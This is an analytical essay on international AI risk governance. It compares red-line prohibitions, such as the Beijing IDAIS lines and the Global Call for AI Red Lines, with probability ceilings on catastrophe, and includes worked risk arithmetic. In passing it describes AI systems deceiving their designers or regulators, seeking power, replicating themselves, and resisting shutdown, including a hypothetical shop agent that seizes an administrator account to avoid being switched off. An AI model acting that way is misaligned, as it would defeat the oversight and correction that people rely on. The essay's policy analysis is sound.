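# Red lines and probability ceilings as international limits on AI risk

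## What an international limit on AI risk must specify

Red lines and probability ceilings are two forms that an international limit on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence could take. A red line prohibits a specific AI use, behaviour or capability outright, whatever its benefits. One example is "No AI system may copy itself without human approval". A developer whose system copied itself without approval would break this rule even if the copying was harmless and useful. A probability ceiling is an agreed maximum probability that a defined activity causes a harm of defined severity within a defined period. An example is "The chance of a catastrophe from AI may not exceed one in a million a year". This rule allows any system or behaviour as long as the total risk stays within that limit.

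Red lines and probability ceilings both mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and catastrophe, which can mean anything from mass deaths to human extinction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems among the routes to large-scale harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard in defining risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Someone must decide separately how much risk to accept.

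### Why a catastrophe in one country concerns the others

Koessler and colleagues point out that much of the danger could come from a small number of decisions about whether to start a large training run or release a model. The companies that make these decisions are in a few countries, but people everywhere would bear the consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, includes a danger level concerning weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A pandemic that began with help from a model trained in California or Beijing would reach countries that had banned such models.

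Exposure alone might only lead governments to build better defences, so the case for a shared limit depends more on competition. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It then dropped that commitment, and now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that total risk depends on all developers together, and that if one paused to add safeguards while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its lead and its influence.

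A company loosening a promise has an obvious interest in this argument, and Anthropic concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reviewers at GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, still thought the change was defensible on balance. They preferred candour about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep in practice, but left open whether the effect would be good.

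The same reasoning applies to states. A government that restrains its own developers bears the full burden of restraint but gets only part of the safety, because the remaining danger comes from abroad. Anthropic therefore wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), 27 nations agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, but they set none there.

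### What the drafters have to settle

Neither sample rule could go into a treaty as it stands, because neither specifies whom it binds, what exactly it limits, what evidence counts, who judges compliance, or what happens after a breach.

Companies train most of the models, so a state that signs a treaty is largely promising what its companies will do, and the treaty has to specify which companies it covers. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold based on compute, the amount of computation used in training. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on further duties. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute only as an initial filter, because regulators can measure it early and easily but it is a poor measure of danger. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) were divided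 about how large a role compute should play, but widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable risk. A probability ceiling must also specify whether it applies to the whole world, to each state or to each developer. With ten developers, allowing each a risk of one in a million a year would permit roughly ten times as much total risk as applying that ceiling to the whole world.

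As for what a limit applies to, there are four candidates:

- A use. The EU Act bans certain applications of AI outright as an "unacceptable risk".
- A behaviour, such as a system copying itself.
- A capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, the company's leaders propose limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people.
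- A probability. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a capability is a source of risk and not itself a risk, because the damage also depends on who uses the system and how well the targets defend themselves. A rule about capabilities therefore restricts something several steps before the harm, while a rule about probabilities restricts the chance of the harm itself, which nobody can observe directly.

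The limit must also define the harm, and existing definitions differ widely. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses the word for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A ceiling of one in a million a year would be far stricter under California's definition than under Anthropic's, because an accident that kills 51 people is much more likely than one that destabilises the world.

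The evidence required is harder to specify. Jackson and colleagues divide the available evidence into tests and experiments, records of past incidents, and expert judgement, and report that there is still no principled way to combine them. They also object to the wording of many existing thresholds. "Meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon describes the right concern, but two honest assessors could apply the phrase differently to the same model. One way to bring the evidence together is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that its model cannot sabotage the company's own research, and support each step with test results and details of its monitoring. Safety cases do not have to cover every danger or produce a number, so a ceiling would also need a quantitative estimate. The drafters must also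 decide whether a developer has to show that its system is within the limit or somebody else has to show that it is not.

Even a good safety case leaves some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all required safeguards are in place. Under the EU AI Act, providers of AI systems in its "high-risk" category must reduce residual risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". Under company frameworks, the company mostly makes that judgment, sometimes with outside reviewers. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is too much. No regulator has authority over states, so an international agreement would have to set up a common judge or leave each government to assess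 its own companies.

Parties to an agreement will want to verify that the others comply. Verification is different from evaluation, such as a laboratory's tests of its own model. To verify those tests, a foreign government would confirm that the laboratory ran them, used the right model and reported the results truthfully.

Finally, a treaty has to define a breach and settle what AI companies should do, and what other governments may do, once one occurs. The experts in the 2025 survey had only limited common ground on what companies should do after crossing a threshold. A breach is easier to define when there is an event to respond to, such as a system copying itself, than when the estimated chance of catastrophe gradually rises from one in two million to one in 500,000. In the second case, the only change is that some analysts have revised a figure, and the drafters must decide whether that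 counts.

### Capability thresholds and the Seoul commitments

AI companies already apply a different kind of limit to themselves, the capability threshold. This is a level of measured AI ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, and it serves as a proxy for risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, compares the published frameworks of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. As a model approaches a threshold, the developer restricts what users can do with it and tightens security to prevent theft of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development, in most cases if the safeguards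 are not good enough.

OpenAI applied such a threshold to its Astra model in 2026. The company ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on August 7 the company could no longer rule out that Astra was at that level. Because of this doubt, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent.

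Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and said that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. It cited the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections and limited the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

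The threshold had effects, some of them burdensome, but a red line at the same capability would have kept Astra off the market. A ceiling would have required a figure for the chance of disaster, whereas OpenAI's standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An outsider cannot tell from those words whether the company would accept one chance in a thousand or only one in a billion.

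| Type of rule | Example | What sets it off | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | No self-copying without human approval | The forbidden act | A breach, whatever the benefits |
| Probability ceiling | At most one in a million a year | An estimate above the number | The risk must come down |
| Capability threshold | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Test results and expert judgement | Stronger safeguards, or a halt if they fall short |
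| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations in the EU Act | The amount of computation in training | Further duties for the provider |

Most of these frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, accepted at the Seoul summit. The companies promised to publish the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds. They also include a conditional prohibition. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes a promise to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. A company that believes its safeguards are adequate may still go ahead, however dangerous the underlying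 capability.

The Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk, and such thresholds would be close to a probability ceiling. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to be doing this, and that it was unclear whether the capability thresholds they used instead kept risk to an acceptable level.

People use "red line" to mean different things. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed the Seoul thresholds as "red lines", meaning points beyond which development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". The campaign for a Global Call for AI Red Lines wants limits on risks that would be unacceptable everywhere. The difference matters more as company frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, turn into law. A government could adopt a rule that people call a red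 line and find that it only requires better safeguards.

### Criteria for comparing the two forms

A limit must first be negotiable, meaning that governments with different interests, values and views of the danger can accept the same text and defend it at home. It must also be verifiable, meaning that they can detect another party's violation using only the access that states and companies are prepared to give. These requirements conflict because vague wording is easier to agree on but harder to check, and inspections thorough enough to settle every doubt may expose trade or military secrets that no government will give up.

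A limit resists gaming if parties cannot satisfy its wording without reducing the danger. Some of the surveyed experts raised concerns about gaming of compute thresholds, and specialists convened by Jackson and colleagues had similar worries about capability tests. A limit can be easy to verify and still be easy to game if what inspectors measure no longer corresponds to the danger the drafters feared.

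A response to a breach is credible if the other parties would carry it out even when doing so harms their own interests, and if a potential violator expects them to. A severe penalty is not necessarily credible, because governments may hesitate to impose it for a small or disputed violation, and a developer who foresees this has less reason to comply.

Fair division concerns who gives up what. Under a strict limit, the states with leading AI companies would forgo the most profit and military advantage, while states without such companies share the danger but receive less of the gain. A limit on the world's total risk makes this problem explicit because the parties must divide a risk budget, the total permitted probability of catastrophe, among those who create the risk. Prohibitions also distribute burdens. For example, a ban on a capability that only two countries are close to reaching would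 burden those two heavily and the others very little for now, though it may also block others that hoped to develop the capability later.

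## What a red line prohibits

Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of banning certain kinds of AI outright to the arms control treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. These treaties rest on the view that some risks are intolerable and that governments should prohibit them instead of managing them. Two well-known attempts to apply this view to AI are a list of five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists drew up in Beijing in March 2024 and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal to governments.

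### The Beijing lines

The Beijing list came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began near Oxford in 2023. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five lines, to which later meetings would add:

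- **Replication or improvement.** A system must not have the ability to duplicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Building new systems that match or exceed its own ability also counts.
- **Power seeking.** No system should take actions "to unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
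- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. They suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as evidence. An untested system would count as unsafe, and whoever judges the evidence would, in effect, decide how much doubt to accept. The signatories also wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and countries to have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard.

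IDAIS met again in Venice in September 2024 to work on enforcing these lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The main addition in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) was the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case", which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Early-warning thresholds work much like the capability thresholds that companies set for themselves, except that they warn of a line that models are prohibited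 from crossing.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive their developers. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They also wanted developers to work on systems that are safe by design, rather than add safety at the end.

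### Abilities, actions and effects

The Beijing red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities. The line on power seeking prohibits an action. The line on weapons mostly prohibits an effect, because whether a system violates it depends on how much other people gain from its help.

A ban on an ability applies before anything has gone wrong. A system that can copy itself without approval breaks the Beijing line even if it never does so, whereas the simpler rule "No AI system may copy itself without human approval" would not affect it until it made a copy. Acting early helps when the harm is hard to undo, as it would be if a system had spread to computers in several countries. But the ban may also cover useful systems. Writing software and managing servers are ordinary commercial tasks, and a model that does both well can probably copy itself if nothing stops it.

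The word "able" is also unclear, because the same model might be able to copy itself from a poorly protected server but not from a well-guarded one. A developer can comply by improving security if the rule covers the model together with its safeguards. If the rule covers the model alone, the developer has to build a model that lacks the skill, which is a much bigger sacrifice.

Whether a model violates a ban on an effect depends partly on things the developer does not control. Advice on growing a pathogen might help a graduate student a lot and an experienced weapons scientist not at all, so someone has to decide whose ability counts and how much they could have found out without the model.

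IDAIS later summarised the Beijing lines as a ban on developing systems that "can" replicate, seek power or deceive their creators. Read literally, that is much wider than the original rule against power-seeking actions, because it covers any system capable of them. The Shanghai demand instead emphasises actions.

### Words of degree

A categorical rule has to sort every case into permitted or forbidden, but four of the five Beijing lines contain a word of degree: "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently". Drafters could replace some of these with numbers. "Serious" losses could mean losses of more than $1 billion, the figure in California's SB 53. "Consistently" could mean a success rate in tests, although one success may be enough for a system that fools its regulators only one time in twenty. "Unduly" is harder to quantify because it implies that there is a proper amount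 of power for an AI system, and the Beijing text does not define that amount.

Leaving such words out can be worse. In September 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that AI must never lower "the barriers to acquiring or deploying prohibited weapons". Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the Global Call, quoted this approvingly in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, his page on the forum LessWrong. The commenter habryka replied that AI had obviously crossed this line already, since the help that existing systems gave with biological weapons was small but greater than zero. On that reading, the line would ban all AI development immediately, which Guterres presumably did not want. Segerie conceded that some proposed lines are useless or even harmful.

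Comparing power seeking with self-replication shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to run an online shop. The agent opens a bank account, hires contractors, asks for more computing power and negotiates better terms with suppliers. Each step increases its power and influence, and each could be part of the job. Most people would probably agree that the agent goes too far if it takes over an administrator's account so that nobody can shut it down. But the Beijing line gives little guidance on the many cases in between, so two honest inspectors could watch the same agent and disagree about whether it had broken the rule.

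People would usually agree on whether a system had broken a ban on unapproved self-replication, because a copy of the system either exists or does not, and there should be a record of whether a person approved it. Some cases are still hard. One commenter on *Global call for AI red lines signed by Nobel laureates*, the organisers' launch post, objected that the ban might cover evolutionary algorithms, which are long-established programs that copy and vary candidate solutions to a problem. Another replied that copying inside a contained program is nothing like releasing a clever virus onto the internet. That reply is sensible, but it relies more on the rule's purpose than on its wording.

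A third commenter linked to a paper whose title said that frontier systems had already "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Segerie responded that the paper showed that self-replication was possible in principle, but that systems at the time could not do it "at full scale on the internet". The Beijing line does not mention scale, so even here the organiser had to add a condition about scale to explain why nobody had crossed the line yet.

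The other half of the line, on self-improvement, is much less clear. Developers already use AI to write code and evaluate models, so AI systems are helping to build their successors. A commenter on the launch post pointed out that a person who rubber-stamps the AI's decisions might hardly slow this down. Humans would then approve every step but perhaps have very little control over the process.

*AI red lines*, by members of a World Economic Forum expert council that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, lists three desirable properties of a red line. The first is clarity, meaning that the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. The second is obvious unacceptability, meaning that a violation would be a severe harm that clearly conflicts with social norms. The third is universality, meaning that the line applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The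 council's nine examples include self-replication, which meets the clarity criterion fairly well, but not power seeking.

The council admits that several of its own examples fall short. What counts as advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows and intends, and countries define defamation and discrimination differently. Its ban on physical attacks by AI might also exempt military systems that comply with the laws of war. Governments might not sign without that exception, but it weakens the claim that the ban is universal.

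### Uses, behaviours and capabilities in the Global Call

The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It now has more than 300 prominent signatories, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or Turing Award. Some senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

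The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines". Its FAQ defines these as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and gives ten examples.

| Example | Category in the FAQ | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Handing launch authority or critical decisions to AI |
| Autonomous weapons | Use | Deploying or using them to kill without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
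| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring |
| Impersonation | Use | Using or deploying AI that deceives people into thinking it is human |
| Children's safety | Use | Generating sexual abuse material, or hidden or manipulative contact with minors |
| Superhuman persuasion | Use | Deploying it to manipulate large populations |
| Cyberattacks | Behaviour | Uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
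| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that make them easier to develop |
| Self-replication | Behaviour | Developing or deploying systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without authorisation |
| Termination | Behaviour | Developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them |

The organisers explain "behaviours" as "what the AI systems can do", and most of their four examples concern capabilities. The World Economic Forum council instead uses the word for actions that a system must not take even when a user asks for them. For example, an AI agent should not spy on someone through a webcam, even if that would help the user.

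The category affects whom a rule binds and when. A government can break a ban on mass surveillance with ordinary AI, so restrictions on the most capable models would not prevent it. The council expects authorities to enforce limits on use mainly by penalising violations afterwards, as with other rules about human conduct, whereas limits on an AI system's behaviour may also require safeguards in its design. A ban on a capability binds the developer before anyone has used the system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the international debate is mostly about bans on capabilities, with developers having to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous capability.

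Several examples also contain conditions, but a rule with a condition can still apply under all circumstances. "Never deploy lethal weapons without meaningful human control" can be an absolute rule about a narrowly described act. But if a rule forbids "uncontrolled release", a developer can argue that its controls are good enough, and the rule then begins to resemble a capability threshold.

The organisers mix red lines on behaviour with capability thresholds. They say company frameworks have started to put red lines on behaviour into practice, but their example is a capability threshold. They quote OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of a model at its Critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. That rule allowed the release of Astra.

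The campaign endorses none of its ten examples and leaves the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats. It reports that the same six areas of concern came up at each of its workshops: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a meeting of experts that produced a similar list of seven, but the participants did not fully agree on the specific lines they discussed. It is much easier to agree that biological weapons are a problem than to agree on how much help with biology a model may give.

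The Call asks for an agreement by the end of 2026, with the lines already operational and "robust enforcement mechanisms" in place. The FAQ has a more modest target for the same date, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them. On November 24, 2026, five weeks before the Call's deadline, Guterres was still urging countries to agree on common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

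### Whether precise lines miss the danger

Some AI researchers think that defining red lines more precisely, the obvious remedy for vague wording, creates a new difficulty. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews were about AI that automates AI research, especially the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last.

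The researchers were split on whether red lines on AI self-improvement would work, and even supporters saw problems. The main one, as a forecaster at a nonprofit put it, is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A red line such as "no runaway self-improvement" describes the fear well but gives an inspector nothing to measure. A maximum score on a test of AI research skills is measurable, but a model might exceed it harmlessly, or stay below it and still speed up research in ways the test misses.

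Others worried that a line drawn too early could block useful work and that one drawn too late would achieve nothing. A researcher at a leading company expected any threshold fixed in advance to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former employee of a leading company was kinder, describing a fixed line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, and five clearly preferred them to rigid thresholds, often saying so without being asked. One of the five wanted mandatory reporting and monitoring so that governments could decide as events unfold.

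The split among the 25 participants is weak evidence, because the sample was small and not random. But the merit of the objection about concrete lines does not depend on how many people share it.

### The missing lines

The Global Call avoids that objection by leaving its lines open, but habryka complained in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* that none of them seemed "very red", in the sense of bright and clear, and that the examples in the FAQ sounded like "generic targets for AI regulation". A reader could support all ten without knowing what would count as crossing one.

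Segerie replied that the exact wording has to come out of negotiations, and that including a specific line in the statement would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team was unsure about the wording, and Segerie thought some versions would do more harm than good. He also denied that the Call was generic, since it asks for an international agreement with hard, enforced prohibitions, not just for companies to test their models. That answers the objection that the Call is ordinary regulation, but leaves open whether its signatories had quite different rules in mind.

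On the launch post, another commenter thought the most important red line was missing, since none of the ten examples mentions superintelligence. The commenter argued that separate bans on weapons or self-replication might not restrain an AI that surpassed people as far as people surpass animals. Segerie answered that the line on self-improvement is meant to stop the systems that would precede superintelligence. This works only if superintelligence arrives mainly through AI improving itself without authorisation, but a developer could also reach it with a person approving each step.

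Other proposals prohibit superintelligence directly, which is the broadest of the proposed categorical limits. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) bars parties from developing or deploying it by any means. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, the parties must also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it. Most of the treaty's practical effect would come from this second rule, which depends on another word of degree, "materially".

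## What a probability ceiling limits

A probability ceiling puts a number where red lines often have words such as "unduly" or "materially". In its general form, the probability that activity A causes harm of at least severity S within time T may not exceed p:

P(A causes harm of severity S or worse within T) ≤ p

The earlier sample rule, which limits the chance of "a catastrophe from AI" to one in a million a year, sets p and T but leaves A and S vague. Drafters have to specify all four terms, because changing any one changes the rule.

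### The four terms

The activity could be as narrow as the release of one model or as broad as all AI development in the world. A limit on each model or developer allows more total risk than the same limit on the whole world. The drafters also have to decide which dangers count toward the limit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, for which regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Although the new limit was more than three times as high, the total risk allowed hardly changed, because the three earlier limits added up to 90 in a million.

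Causation is harder to determine for AI than for rockets. A court might ask whether the harm would have happened without the model, but a general-purpose technology contributes a little to a vast number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a rule could count only direct harm, which would include an attack by someone using the model but not the harm to workers who lose their jobs to it. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit the increase in risk, which requires a baseline. If each company compares its model with a world that already contains its rivals' models, each may find that its model adds very little risk, even if the models together add a lot.

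An estimate of AI risk can more than double depending on how severe an outcome it counts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes two 2023 estimates by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, both covering the ten years after people build AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Christiano put the chance that most humans die at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future at 46%. On these estimates, the risk would be below a 30% ceiling, which would be absurdly high, if the ceiling covered only the death of most humans, but above it if the ceiling covered irreversible damage to humanity's future. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to the phrase "similarly bad outcomes" because it is unclear which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Benthall also thinks "AI" is too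 imprecise to name a hazard.

The period a ceiling covers matters just as much. Freitas Groff (2023) distinguishes the risk over 10 years, the risk over 50 years and the risk per event, such as the invention of a technology. Many public estimates give no period, so nobody can compare them directly with an annual ceiling. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would fit companies' business cycle, but developing a biological weapon may take several years. An annual ceiling therefore has to specify whether the harm must occur in the same year as the model's release, or whether an attack in 2031 counts against a model released in 2027.

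### What an annual limit allows over time

If the chance of a catastrophe is p in every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A ceiling of 1% a year therefore allows a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%, over 50 years.

Some experts think the actual risk is around that level. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a chance of more than 10% that AI causes human extinction within the next decade. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year.

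But much of the risk could fall in the few years when developers first build systems more capable than people. An annual ceiling of 1% would limit the risk in each of those years. A ten-year ceiling of 9.6% would allow the same total risk over the decade, but developers could take all of it in one year.

The table applies several annual ceilings to human extinction, assuming a population of eight billion.

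| Annual ceiling | Chance over 50 years | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 20,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 80 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 20 million | 8 |

The last column multiplies the probability by the number of people who would die. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain why small reductions in risk are worthwhile. Lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation.

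Eighty expected deaths a year may sound tolerable for a technology with large benefits, but in this case almost every year would have no deaths and one year might have eight billion. One can reasonably argue that a crash that kills 100 people is no worse than 100 crashes that kill one person each, since each death matters equally and money spent on preventing rare disasters might save more lives if spent on common accidents. This argument is much weaker for extinction, because nobody would survive to recover or learn from the mistake, and no later generations would exist. According to Koessler and colleagues, anyone setting a threshold has to make value judgements, including how much those later generations should count.

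### Stricter limits for larger disasters

Some regulators already treat one large accident as worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. Koessler and colleagues cite the Dutch nuclear industry, where the annual probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people may not exceed 10⁻⁵/N². The limit is one in 100,000 for 10 deaths, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each time the death toll rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold, so the permitted number of expected deaths falls tenfold.

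If the same formula applied to eight billion deaths, the limit would be about one in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10²²) a year. No analysis of an AI system could show that a risk is that low, and the formula was presumably never meant for extinction. A treaty could instead set one ceiling for accidents that kill more than 50 people, a lower one for those that kill more than a million, and the lowest for extinction. Regulators commonly set different probability limits for different severities in this way, at least for deaths.

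Existing safety standards set very different limits. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, a British standard for transporting dangerous substances treats a probability of one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. A Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels sets the same two limits at one in a billion and one in 100 billion. Drafters copying an established industry could therefore justify numbers that differ by a factor of 100,000.

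Setting two limits creates a zone between them. An operator in that zone may continue only if it reduces the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This principle, which began in British law, is known as "as low as reasonably practicable". An AI treaty could have a similar zone between an absolute maximum and a level below which no further action is needed.

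### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who also campaigns for red lines, proposed a specific number for the acceptable chance of extinction in at least three interviews or statements in late 2025. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, the journalist Whitworth quotes his basic argument that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony on December 2, 2025, before the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Russell said that people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

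Russell explained the number, one in 100 million, at greater length on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO. He started with a chance of one in a million a year for a nuclear meltdown, and said that some plants get it down to one in ten million. He then estimated that natural events on the scale of extinction, such as giant asteroid impacts, have a chance of between one in 500 million and one in a billion a year. One in 100 million is lower than the chance of a meltdown at the safest plants and higher than his estimate for natural extinction events.

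Each step is open to question. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the US limit for reactor core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, and that the French limit is ten times stricter. The US limit is one in a million for a large release of radioactivity, which is worse than core damage. So Russell's starting point is stricter than the official limits for something like a meltdown.

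Russell's proposed extinction limit of one in 100 million seems too lenient. It is only ten to a hundred times stricter than his two figures for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more people than any reactor accident. It is also five to ten times the asteroid risk he cites, yet he asked in his testimony for a risk "comparable or better" than the natural background. One in a billion fits that standard better. Russell did not calculate his limit from a model of AI risk, so it is best read as a judgement about the right order of magnitude.

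Whether one in 100 million is strict depends on the comparison. Extinction would kill everyone, so the ceiling also limits each person's annual chance of dying this way to one in 100 million. That is 100 times stricter than the one-in-a-million limit many regulators use for individuals. But under the Swiss standard, even a chance ten times smaller than Russell's ceiling is too high for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The Swiss limit applies to a single site rather than the whole world, which explains some of the difference, but it is still odd to allow a higher chance of extinction.

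Russell mainly wanted to show how far AI is from any such standard. Whitworth lists three chief executives' estimates of catastrophic risk: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", and on the podcast he said that companies needed to make them millions of times safer.

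Neither multiple follows directly from the numbers. The ceiling is annual, but the executives' estimates, as quoted, have no time period, so dividing 25% by one in 100 million to get 25 million is invalid. If Amodei's 25% covered ten years, it would be about 2.8% a year, or 2.8 million times the ceiling. Over 50 years it would be about 0.57% a year, or 570,000 times the ceiling. The severity may also differ, because according to Whitworth, Amodei was estimating the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity, which could include disasters that people survive.

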